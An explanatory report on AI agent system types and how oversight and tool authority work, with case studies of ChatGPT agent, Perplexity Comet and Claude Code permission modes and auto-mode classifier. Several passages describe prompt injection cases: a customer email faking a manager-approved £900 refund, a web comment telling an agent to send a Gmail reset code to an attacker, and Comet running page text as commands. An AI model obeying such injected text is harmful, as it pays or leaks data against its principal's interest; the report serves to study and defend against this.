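# Types of AI agent systems, from digital assistants to agent swarms: who oversees them and who may use which tools

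## The five types of agent system, and what oversight and tool authority mean

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model works on a task in a loop. It plans a step, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a payment service, reads the result and continues. An agent system consists of one agent, or of several that affect one another. Companies sell agents that write software, shop online, process documents and answer customers. These systems differ in how much they do before a person checks their work, and in how many agents share a task. People often line them up from the digital assistant, which waits for its user, to the swarm, in which many agents coordinate among themselves. Whether control over tools spreads out and human oversight weakens along this line, as people often assume, depends on how "control over tools" and "oversight" are defined, because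 each term has more than one meaning.

### The agent loop and the harness

A language model alone only produces text. It becomes an agent when software keeps it in a repeating cycle of planning, acting and observing, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. Reid and colleagues call this software the harness. It translates the model's output into actions and the outcomes back into input, and developers can build approval checkpoints into it.

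*From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) writes the loop out as an algorithm. The algorithm starts with a goal, a set of tools, a memory and a set of policies. In each round, the software assembles a context from the current state, the memory and the policies, and the model proposes a next step. If the proposal violates a policy, a repair step changes it. If the proposal is a tool call, the software runs the tool, records the result and begins another round. Any other proposal becomes the final answer. If the run reaches a set number of rounds without an answer, the software ends it and escalates the task.

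A shop might handle refunds with an agent that has four tools: read mail, look up order, pay refund and send mail. A customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived broken. In the first round, the model outputs a request to read the mail, the harness runs it, and the complaint enters the model's context. The next three rounds look up the order, pay the refund and send a reply. In the fifth, the model outputs a closing message with no tool call, which ends the loop. The model itself never touches the payment service. Alenezi stresses that tool calls pass through typed interfaces, sandboxes and policies outside the model. A harness can therefore refuse a call whatever the model outputs. This matters for security because most of the attacks that *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) collects target the stages where the model reasons and selects an action, before any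 tool has run.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's post about its coding agent Codex, describes a turn as beginning with the user's message and ending with a message from the agent, which returns control to the user. In between, there can be many rounds of model output and tool calls. A refund system that waits for a clerk's approval at the end of every turn may already have paid the refund by then.

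### Who chooses the next step

The five types differ in where the choice of the next step lies.

- A digital assistant works for one user and waits for that user at each turn or before consequential actions. The model proposes, and the user lets the step go ahead or stops it.
- An autonomous agent is a single agent that carries out a task of many steps without approval of each one. The model's output settles every step.
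- A delegating agent, also called an orchestrator, splits a task and gives the parts to other agents, its subagents. It settles who does what, and each subagent settles the steps inside its own part.
- A pipeline runs several agents or model calls in an order that a developer fixed beforehand, and each hands its result to the next. Nobody chooses the next stage while the system is running.
- A swarm consists of several agents that coordinate as peers, with no agent in charge. What happens next depends on the messages they exchange and on what they find in shared files.

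Real systems do not always fit these five types. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without a loop as an agent, so by their definition a pipeline of single model calls contains no agents, even if its seller says it does. They also describe staged customer-service systems in which a router passes the query to a specialist and often only one agent is active at a time. The industry uses "swarm" loosely, and products called swarms often have an agent in charge.

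Systems of several agents can also form without anyone designing them. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, including a file that both can edit. When they consulted industry, they found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in mid-2026, except in coding products that start worker agents for parts of a job. But two employees' assistants can become linked through a shared calendar or document, and each one's behaviour can then depend on the other's. One organisation may govern all the linked agents, several may share a set of rules, or nobody may govern the whole system.

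### Tool permission and tool authority

Tool permission is an agent's right to call a given tool directly. A list of the agents that have this permission doesn't fully show who controls the tool, because it leaves out agents that can get others to call it.

Computer security distinguishes permission from authority. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a dissertation on how to combine programs that may not trust one another, gives an example in which Alice has permission to write to a system file. Bob does not, but he has permission to talk to Alice, and she writes into the file any text he asks her to. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file. His authority comes from both the permissions and Alice's behaviour. If Alice starts to check Bob's requests, his authority shrinks even though no permission has changed.

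It follows that a check of permissions alone is unsafe. Miller considers a policy that should never let Bob reach some object. Reading off Bob's current permissions is trivial, but it cannot reveal indirect access. The quantity that matters is Bob's eventual authority, everything he will in fact be able to cause, and nobody can compute that in general because it depends on how programs will behave. What one can do is work with larger sets that are sure to contain it:

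eventual authority ⊆ behaviour-based bound ⊆ topology-based bound

The topology-based bound depends only on who can reach whom, on the assumption that anyone might pass anything on. It is easy to calculate, and if an access is missing from it, Bob will never have that access. But it also rules out many harmless arrangements. The behaviour-based bound also uses what is known about some participants, for instance that Alice accepts only certain requests, so it rules out fewer arrangements. Miller's definitions were informal. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, including Miller, 2016) later proposed formal ones for a small object-oriented language.

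An AI agent's tool authority is everything it can cause to be done with tools, either by calling them itself or by getting another agent to call them. Language models make this authority harder to bound, because the tighter bound depends on predictable behaviour. Reid and colleagues note that developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind an instruction. They describe the resulting failure, traditionally called the confused deputy, in which an agent without a permission sends a request to an agent that has it, and the second agent treats the request as sanctioned. It is therefore safer to assume the topology-based bound for the models themselves, which counts everything an agent could cause through the agents and tools it can reach. Ordinary code can still tighten that bound. If the refund tool rejects any amount above the price of the order and pays only to the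 card the customer used, no agent can cause a larger payment, however persuasive its message. Passing on narrower permissions at each step of a chain also limits authority.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it works for, which here is the shop. But the agent also reads text that the customer writes, and the model may mistake some of it for instructions, which is known as prompt injection. A customer who is only permitted to email the shop may therefore, through the agent, have the authority to pay himself.

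### Before, during and after an action

Reid and colleagues define oversight as keeping agent activity visible in a way that lets the people responsible interpret it and intervene. The timing of an intervention makes a large difference.

An approval gate can pause the harness before an action until a person or a separate check allows it. Somebody can also monitor the agent during a run and halt it. After the run, a reviewer can read the trace, the recorded sequence of inputs, tool calls and results, and correct what went wrong. If an agent is about to pay a wrong refund, a gate can prevent the payment. Monitoring prevents it only if the person notices and reacts before the payment call, perhaps within seconds. Review comes too late to prevent it, though the shop may get its money back and can change the system before the next customer writes.

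*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the makers of 30 widely used agents disclosed about such controls as of the end of 2025. Three developer tools ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as file edits and commands. Four browser agents have checks only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Five products offer a "watch mode" for critical actions. Ten show detailed traces, and six show only a summary of the reasoning. Twenty have a documented way to pause or stop the agent, while four that run autonomously have none documented. Some enterprise platforms only let a customer stop all agents at once. The index relies on public documents and correspondence with developers, not experiments, so a missing entry may mean poor documentation rather than a missing control.

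A control that exists on paper can also be weak in practice. Reviewers who face a stream of approval requests tend to tire and to trust the system too much, and Reid and colleagues warn that their scrutiny can become a reflex. In Miller's terms, a clerk who approves every refund is in Alice's position, because the agent needs the clerk's consent but always gets it, and so has full authority to pay. The reasoning that a model writes in a trace does not always match the strategy it follows, so the record of tool calls is firmer evidence of what the agent did than the stated reasons are of why.

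### The five user roles

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides a widely used scale for human oversight. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and it names each of five levels after the role left to the user. To show that the levels are a matter of design, the paper describes how an agent with the same model and tools would handle one request at each level. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

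- L1, operator: The user plans and drives the work. The agent suggests search queries or summarises a report, and it carries out nothing that the user has not requested or approved.
- L2, collaborator: User and agent both plan and work, often in parallel. The user can edit the agent's plan, keep some tasks and take over the agent's work at any time.
- L3, consultant: The agent leads and consults the user about preferences and expert knowledge. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
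- L4, approver: The agent involves the user only when it is stuck, lacks a password or reaches a consequential action. The user can specify beforehand which actions need approval.
- L5, observer: The user can read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

A very capable agent can operate at L1, and a weak one can operate at L5 on a simple task. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends partly on tools. In their example, an agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision has little agency but much autonomy. The levels therefore measure how involved the user is, and a system's level does not show what its tools can do.

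Feng and colleagues use "user" to mean whoever issues the initial request, which can be another agent. A level therefore describes human oversight only when the user is human. For example, a subagent might work at L2 with a delegating agent as its collaborator and no person involved. Feng and colleagues also note that L4 and L5 agents carry similar risks if a simple approval is all that keeps the L4 agent from doing what the L5 agent does by itself.

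*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) also uses the scale, to describe agents that organisations build for themselves, and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. Staufer and colleagues rated their 30 products on it and found that one product can cover several levels. Ordinary chat sits at L1, while a "deep research" mode in the same product can run at L3 to L5. Other scales number their levels differently. The one from Shahriar and colleagues runs from 0 to 3. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, includes the scale of Feng and colleagues, on which the user is the "consultant" at level 3 and the system takes the lead, as well as a scale on which the AI is the "consultant" at level 2 and acts only when somebody invokes it.

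### One refund, five systems

The shop could build its refund system in any of the five ways. The tools might be divided differently than shown below, but the pattern would be much the same. The third column is based on the cautious assumption that every agent may act on whatever another agent passes to it.

| Type | Who holds which tool | What each agent can cause through others | Where a person can stop the payment |
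|---|---|---|---|
| Digital assistant | One agent holds all four | Nothing, since there is no other agent | At an approval gate before each payment |
| Autonomous agent | One agent holds all four | Nothing, since there is no other agent | Only by watching the run and halting it in time |
| Delegating agent | Delegating agent: none. Mail subagent: read mail, send mail. Order subagent: look up order. Payment subagent: pay refund | Delegating agent: all four tools. Each subagent: the other subagents' tools, through what it reports back | At a gate on the payment subagent's tool, or by halting the system before the delegating agent assigns the payment |
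| Pipeline | Stage 1: read mail. Stage 2: look up order. Stage 3: pay refund. Stage 4: send mail | Stage 1: lookup, payment and reply. Stage 2: payment and reply. Stage 3: reply. Stage 4: nothing | At a gate between stages 2 and 3 |
| Swarm | Four peers with one tool each | Every agent: the other three tools, by asking its peers | At a gate on the payment agent's tool. There is no agent in charge through which to halt the others |

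Now suppose the customer's mail says that a manager has approved a £900 refund and that the agent should pay it at once. The autonomous agent reads the mail and holds the payment tool, so only the model's judgement can prevent the payment. With the digital assistant, a clerk sees a request to pay £900 on a £40 order and has a fair chance of noticing the discrepancy. In the pipeline, the agent that reads the mail cannot pay anything, but if it passes on "manager approved £900", the payment stage may pay. In the swarm, the false claim may reach the payment agent through the order agent, and the message may no longer show that the claim came from the customer.

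Dividing the tools among several agents therefore helps only if something checks what the agents send each other. Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents exchange defined fields instead of free text. An agent that can send only a claim number and an amount can't pass on a story about a manager, although the amount can still be wrong. The price check inside the refund tool catches a wrong amount in all five systems, because every payment has to go through that tool.

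The direction of the links also matters. Results in the pipeline travel only forward, so the last stage can cause nothing beyond the mail it sends. If it could write to the shop's own inbox, it might start a new run, which would give it a way to reach the payment tool too. With delegation, halting the delegating agent does not necessarily halt the subagents it has already started, so Reid and colleagues want shutdown signals to pass down to the subagents.

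### Two variables behind one range

Shahriar and colleagues distinguish how many agents share the work from how much the system does without human approval. Placing systems on a single line from assistant to swarm combines these two properties. They note that a copilot and a fully autonomous agent may run on the same model and differ only in whether a person approves actions before they happen.

The shop's digital assistant and its autonomous agent have the same four tools and the same single loop, and differ only in the gate. The delegating agent, the pipeline and the swarm differ from these in the number of agents and the links between them, and the shop can put a gate in front of the payment in any of them or leave it out. A swarm with a gate on its payment tool gives a clerk more say over the money than an autonomous agent without a gate. The levels assigned to products in the index don't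 follow the number of agents either. Staufer and colleagues place browser agents, which can consist of a single agent, at L4 to L5, and deployed enterprise workflows often at L3 to L5.

Tool authority does not follow the line any better. Direct permissions are most concentrated in the two single-agent systems and most divided in the pipeline and the swarm. But every agent in the swarm can potentially reach every tool, while the last stage of the pipeline can reach only one.

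The number of agents still has some effect on oversight. Reid and colleagues observe that actions and messages multiply with the number of agents, and that the reasons for a decision are scattered across several contexts, so no single log holds them all. A clerk at the swarm's payment gate can refuse the £900, but she may have to read four agents' messages to find out where the figure came from.

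## Digital assistants that ask before they act: ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent was a mode of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT that could use websites, run code and read a user's connected accounts. OpenAI released it on 17 July 2025 and has since replaced it with a product called ChatGPT Work. It was a digital assistant because it paused for the user before consequential actions, although it could take many steps between pauses. OpenAI published test results for the agent's safeguards, which few makers of agents do.

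### One task from start to finish

Suppose a user is going to a conference in Lisbon. She asks the agent to find the dates in her email, compare hotels near the venue in a spreadsheet, and book the best one under €150 a night.

She first chooses agent mode from a menu in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, the agent then works on its own virtual computer, which OpenAI hosts. It has a browser, which it operates by looking at screenshots and clicking, and a terminal for running commands and code. It can also read accounts she has connected, such as Gmail. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, gave the usual length of a task as 5 to 30 minutes.

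The agent finds the dates through Gmail and builds the spreadsheet in the terminal, which has very limited internet access. At launch, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the terminal could only send requests to download images or certain datasets, such as official government ones. This makes it hard for a script in the terminal to upload her emails to a stranger's server. But in the browser, the agent can type text into forms on any site that OpenAI has not blocked, and OpenAI lists as a risk that it might enter private information there by mistake.

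When the hotel site requires a login, the agent pauses and the user takes over the virtual browser. The system takes no screenshots while she is in control, so the model does not see her password. She then hands control back, and the agent continues in her account. The browser keeps its cookies between sessions, so the agent may still be logged in during her next task unless she logs out or deletes them.

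When a user logged the agent into webmail in the browser, instead of connecting Gmail, OpenAI's system switched on "watch mode" for the rest of the run. In this mode, the agent paused whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI also used it for other sensitive contexts, such as bank accounts.

The agent asks her to confirm the booking before it completes the purchase. She can check the hotel, dates and price, and have the agent correct any mistake. OpenAI trained the agent to ask before it finalises actions that affect the outside world, such as making a purchase or sending an email. It doesn't need approval to read her messages or choose hotels for the shortlist. She can interrupt or stop the agent at any point.

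The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry rates the product at L2 to L4 on the scale of user roles. It reaches L2 because the user and agent can hand control back and forth, L3 because the agent can ask for feedback, and L4 because the agent sometimes goes ahead without approval if the user doesn't answer its question.

Employers had other controls. Agent mode was off by default in enterprise workspaces, and the workspace owner chose which apps the agent could use. But the compliance logs recorded only the conversations, so an employer could use them to see what an employee had asked for but not the agent's individual actions on the virtual computer, such as clicks.

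### How reliably the agent asked

The software around the model enforces the limits on the terminal, but the confirmation before a purchase depends on the model's training. If the model fails to identify an action as consequential, it may proceed without requesting confirmation.

In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked for confirmation before 91.0% of the actions that called for it, about as often as the two versions of its predecessor, Operator (90.8% and 92.1%). OpenAI thinks the true rate is higher, because many of the apparent failures were errors in the evaluation. Among critical actions, the rate was 100% for financial transactions and changes to editing permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages, so the agent would very probably have asked about the hotel. However, OpenAI ran these tests itself and doesn't report the number of trials.

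OpenAI trained the agent to refuse gambling, purchases of regulated goods and transfers between financial accounts, even with the user's consent. In tests it refused 97% of disallowed financial tasks such as gambling, but only 89% of high-stakes ones such as account transfers. It did worse on the high-stakes tasks than both versions of the older Operator, which had refused 92% and 98% of them.

Confirmation also does little against a prompt injection that makes the agent leak data without making a purchase or sending an email. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a restaurant that suits her calendar and recent emails. A malicious comment on a web page contains instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to an attacker's site. The model ignored irrelevant instructions in 95% of test cases in the visual browser. But when an attack required it to fetch sensitive information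 first, it resisted only 67% of the time, compared with 75% for the better version of Operator.

These tests covered the model alone, without the monitors, filters and confirmations around it, so the complete product presumably did better. Still, the model failed to resist a third of such attacks, which is a good reason to restrict what its tools can reach. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent at launch so that attackers couldn't use it to extract information about the user.

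### What replaced ChatGPT agent

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes it as an agent that can work on a project for hours. The help page for the earlier product, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, now says that product is no longer available but gives no date. OpenAI also retired Atlas, its separate browser with a built-in agent, and scheduled it to stop working on 9 August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

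At first the replacement, ChatGPT Work, could do less. It uses a remote browser, which OpenAI calls the cloud browser. OpenAI's July instructions, *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, limited it to public pages and ruled out logins and payments. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a user complained that Work could open LinkedIn but could not get past the login. On 25 August OpenAI added logins for Plus and Pro subscribers.

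| | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Cloud browser, July 2026 | Cloud browser, since late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | Any site that OpenAI has not blocked | Public pages only | Asks before each new site, unless the user changes the setting |
| Login | User takes over the browser | Not possible | User fills in a secure form |
| Payment | After the user confirms | Not possible | After the user confirms, if the site supports it |
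| User leaves | Watch mode pauses the run on sensitive sites | Task continues until it needs the user | Task continues until it needs the user |

According to the current version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, permission to visit a site is separate from approval of actions taken there. Users can let ChatGPT judge each address and ask only about those that seem unsafe, or they can allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Either way, ChatGPT is supposed to ask before it confirms a booking or makes a payment. Before a user enters a password, a second model checks the login request for signs of phishing.

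OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes the separate settings for connected apps. At the strictest setting, ChatGPT asks before it reads or changes anything. A looser setting lets it read without asking, and the next also lets it take actions it classes as low-risk. For some apps, a user can allow every supported action without further prompts. When ChatGPT asks, it shows a card with the app and the proposed action, and the user can refuse, allow it once or, in some cases, allow such actions from then on.

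The default is to allow low-risk actions. OpenAI extended this default to newly connected health data on 14 September, explaining that more than 70% of users of its health feature already let ChatGPT use such data without asking each time. That figure covers data use, not payments, but it suggests that many people turn off a prompt when they can.

Some checks no longer involve a person. OpenAI's models review important actions in connected tools before they happen, mainly to prevent unauthorised sharing of sensitive information. Employers can now oversee the agent better, because the compliance logs cover its actions as well as the conversations.

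The largest change for an individual user is that she no longer has to be present while the agent works. A cloud browser task continues after she closes her computer, and OpenAI's instructions for it do not mention watch mode. She has more settings to choose from beforehand, but during the run she may see the task only when ChatGPT asks for something. On 29 September OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations within limits the user sets. Depending on those limits, a dot can be closer to an autonomous agent than to an assistant.

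### What the AI Agent Index found

The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, can be used to compare ChatGPT agent with other products. The researchers selected 30 products from 95 candidates. Each had to be publicly available, serve general purposes, and reliably make at least three tool calls on its own. It also had to attract at least 10,000 web searches or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or come from a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or was prominent by other measures, such as having signed certain AI safety commitments. The researchers recorded 45 fields of information about each product, 1,350 in all, from documentation, websites, demos and published papers. They sometimes created accounts to view an interface, but they did not test how the agents behaved. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four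 of the 30 products drew substantive comments. The researchers found no information for 227 fields, and the gaps were worst on safety, where 135 of 240 fields were empty.

Twelve of the products are chat applications and five are browser agents. The other 13 are enterprise workflow products, many of which run without human involvement once a company has deployed them. Staufer and colleagues place chat assistants such as Claude, Gemini and ordinary ChatGPT at L1 to L3, because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message. They place browser agents at L4 to L5. ChatGPT agent was among the 20 products with a documented way to pause or stop the agent, and among the five that show critical actions live.

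ChatGPT agent's range of L2 to L4 extends above that of ordinary chat assistants, even though it ran in the same window. A user might ask which hotels near the venue are good and get a paragraph of text. If she then typed "book the second one" in agent mode, the software would start acting on a website in her name. Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate which requests have consequences outside the chat. In 2025 a user at least had to switch on agent mode. In ChatGPT Work, she chooses Work, but ChatGPT decides when to use the browser. She gets some notice when it requests access to a new site, unless she has turned such requests off.

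An index of public documents can record that a product asks before a payment, but not whether users read the request, how long they look at it or how often they refuse. People who face many such requests may approve them out of habit. The Index also cannot show whether a control works when someone needs it. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes the reviewer being asked to take over the cloud browser and finding the interface frozen. The Index also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI had withdrawn both ChatGPT agent and Atlas by the autumn of 2026.

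### Perplexity Comet

Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent from Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine. Staufer and colleagues rate it at L4 to L5, the highest in the Index. They found that Comet lacks the approval gates that ChatGPT agent had for sensitive operations, and that the user can't easily intervene or steer it until it finishes a request. By their account, Comet could book the hotel in Lisbon without first asking the user to confirm the price.

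The Index lists five browser agents, but its counts by level of user involvement add up to six. It counts four that check with the user at high-risk steps such as payments, and two, Comet and Browser Use, that give the user no role during a run. Either the four include products from another category, or at least one product belongs to both groups.

If an agent doesn't ask for approval before it acts, a successful prompt injection can lead directly to an action. Security researchers showed in 2025 that Perplexity's Comet could execute text on a malicious web page as a command, and that specially written web addresses could extract data from services connected to it. Perplexity has published research on defences against prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety test results for Comet itself.

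ChatGPT agent attached a cryptographic signature to every request it sent to a website, so the site could verify where the request came from. No other product in the Index did this. Amazon complained that Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself as an agent when it shopped on its site, and sued Perplexity in November 2025.

Amazon's case against Perplexity concerned whose permission an agent needs. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to stop using Comet in Amazon customers' accounts, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon Wins US Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots*. She wrote that Comet entered "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". An appeals court lifted the order on 4 August, according to Campbell's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (2026). It considered the user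 who directs Comet, rather than Perplexity, to be the one accessing the site. The court left that ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The decision concerned a temporary order and did not settle the whole dispute. For now, it favours the view that customers can give an agent access to their own accounts even if the shop objects. Shops can still try to block agents by technical means, and OpenAI warns that some websites block the cloud browser even though they open normally in the user's own browser.

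## Autonomous agents that work alone: Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It works on the developer's own computer, usually in a terminal, where it reads and edits files and runs commands. Unless something restricts a command, it has the same effect as if the developer had typed it. A setting called the permission mode determines how often Claude Code stops for approval, and the developer can change it during a task by pressing Shift+Tab. The same product, with the same model and tools, can therefore switch between being a digital assistant and an autonomous agent. New sessions now normally start with Claude Code working as an autonomous agent.

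### The six permission modes

Suppose a developer at the shop asks Claude Code to fix a mistake in the code that calculates refunds. Claude Code has to read the code, edit a file and run the tests. It might then deploy the new version to the live site. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes, and the job runs differently depending on the mode.

- **Manual:** Claude Code reads the project's files without asking, but stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The developer approves the edit, the test run and the deployment separately.
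- **Accept edits:** Claude Code can also create and change files in the project folder and run a few common file commands there, including the one that deletes files. It still asks before it runs the tests or deploys. This mode suits developers who prefer to look through all the changes afterwards.
- **Plan:** Claude Code investigates and writes a plan, and it can't edit the code until the developer approves the plan. When she does, she also chooses whether to approve each edit by hand or switch to auto mode, so one approval can replace dozens.
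- **Auto:** A second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the developer's place. The edit and the tests normally go ahead, but the classifier blocks a deployment that she has not specifically asked for.
- **Don't ask:** Claude Code refuses every action that would otherwise need approval, unless the developer has allowed it beforehand. If her list contains only the test command, Claude Code can run the tests but can't edit the file or deploy. The mode is meant for automated jobs that nobody watches.
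- **Bypass permissions:** Claude Code runs almost everything at once, including the deployment. Anthropic advises developers to use this mode only in isolated environments, such as a container without internet access, where the agent can't damage the computer itself.

Nobody approves anything during a run in "don't ask" or "bypass permissions" mode, so the two look alike on a scale of human involvement, but their tool permissions are very different. "Don't ask" limits the agent to a short list that a person wrote in advance, while "bypass permissions" lets it do almost everything the developer's account can do.

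Developers and their employers can add rules on top of a mode. A deny rule blocks a tool or command in every mode, even bypass. According to Anthropic, Claude Code enforces these rules rather than the model, so a prompt can change what the model attempts but not what Claude Code allows. A deny rule is therefore firmer than ChatGPT agent's practice of asking the user to confirm a purchase, which depended on the model's training.

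In bypass mode, Claude Code also stops to ask the developer when a rule explicitly requires a prompt or when the employer has set a connected service to ask. It does the same before running commands that would delete critical folders, such as the developer's home directory. In the terminal, if the developer doesn't answer that prompt within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the command and carries on with other work. Developers can now switch off this prompt in bypass mode by setting the variable CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS. The check covers only two deletion commands and can miss some uses of them, so Anthropic recommends that developers also use a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files a command can change.

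Claude Code's default mode has changed during 2026. Developers first had to turn auto mode on themselves, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic later made it the default on some subscriptions, and since version 2.1.283 it has been the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Developers who had chosen another mode keep it, and employers can disable auto mode. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law start in Manual mode, as do scripted runs, in which Claude Code blocks any action that needs approval.

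### How auto mode decides

Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order, starting with the developer's and employer's rules. It then allows reads and most edits inside the project folder, but not edits to certain protected files, such as its own settings. Nearly everything else, mainly commands and network access, goes to the classifier. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows every command, because they would leave the classifier with nothing to review.

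By default, the classifier is lenient inside the project and stricter outside it. It lets Claude Code upload the corrected refund code to the project's shared repository, even to the main branch. It blocks deployments to a live system, mass deletion of cloud storage and commands that tear down cloud infrastructure. It also stops the agent from merging a change that no human has approved, or from launching another agent without approvals or a sandbox.

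When the classifier blocks an action, the model receives a reason and continues. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer. If a scripted run has nobody to ask, the action does not run and the agent keeps working.

Anthropic designed the classifier to be harder to deceive than the agent it checks. Claude Code sends the classifier the developer's messages and the agent's commands, but removes the contents of files and web pages that the agent has read. A malicious comment in a downloaded file therefore can't reach the classifier directly. It can still mislead the agent, and the classifier then has to recognise that the developer didn't ask for the resulting command.

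The developer can also set limits in conversation. If she writes "don't push", the classifier blocks uploads until she lifts the ban. But the ban can be lost in a long conversation, because the classifier rereads the conversation each time and Claude Code may remove her message when it shortens the conversation to fit the model's context. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must always hold. Approvals have to be specific. "You can force-push" doesn't permit a forced upload that overwrites the repository's history, because it doesn't name the branch.

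A classifier has an advantage over a person who has already answered 50 prompts, because boredom doesn't affect its decisions. However, it has to infer what the developer wants from the conversation, which may leave out things she knows. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses two sets of data from late 2025 and early 2026. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. The second comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic's researchers could follow whole sessions, and includes a sample of 500,000 sessions.

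In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

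Claude made these judgements from the context of each call, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data. They checked its answers against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. The 80% figure also includes agents whose only safeguard is a restriction on their tools, so it doesn't mean that people oversaw 80% of the calls.

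Anthropic also could not link the API calls into sessions or see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later. It could not tell real actions from tests, and it believes that many of the riskiest calls were security evaluations. Agents that make more calls count for more in the sample, which helps explain why software engineering accounts for nearly half of it. The figures count tool calls to one company's models, so they can't show what share of deployed agents anyone supervises.

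In a comparison of Claude Code users, those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action beforehand and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but other explanations are possible. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some people may just have been changing the settings to what they had preferred from the start. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give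 up after 20.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then became somewhat shorter. The study was done before auto mode became the default. Now that it is, a developer who works without approving each step may never have chosen to.

### Why approval requests lose value

The journalist Timothy Lee describes testing an earlier version of Claude Code in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*. That version needed his approval before running potentially harmful commands. He often didn't understand what the agent was about to do or why, and he soon got annoyed at having to approve commands repeatedly. He began to give it blanket permission for many common commands.

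Lee had two separate problems. The first was that he couldn't judge commands he didn't understand, however carefully he read them, though a clearer explanation might have helped. The second was the number of requests, which wears down even an expert. A later study by Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so a prompt every few minutes adds up to hundreds a week.

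The rarity of serious actions makes this worse. If 0.8% of a developer's approval requests were for irreversible actions, as in the API sample, she would see about eight in every 1,000, and even those would mostly be legitimate. After several hundred harmless requests, she could reasonably approve the next one without reading it, and the gate would then protect her only if a dangerous request looked different from the others. Asking her to approve only the irreversible actions would require much more attention per request but much less overall. The software would first have to identify those actions correctly, which auto mode tries to do with a classifier.

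Claude Code makes it easy for users to stop answering permission prompts. When a command needs approval in Manual mode, one of the options can be "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and ends most later requests. Anthropic recommends auto mode partly to reduce "prompt fatigue".

The February data fit this account, since the share of sessions without manual approval doubled with experience. But they show how many people stop using approval prompts, not how closely the others read them. Researchers could measure attention directly by planting harmful requests among ordinary ones and counting how many users refuse the harmful ones.

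### Supervising without approving each step

A user who approves fewer actions may still supervise the agent well. Anthropic argues that good oversight requires people to be able to intervene when it matters, not to approve every action, and it opposes rules that would require such approval. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view, since it sells the agent and fewer approval prompts make the agent more useful, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Someone who watches the work and stops it when it goes wrong may catch more mistakes than someone who approves 200 actions one by one.

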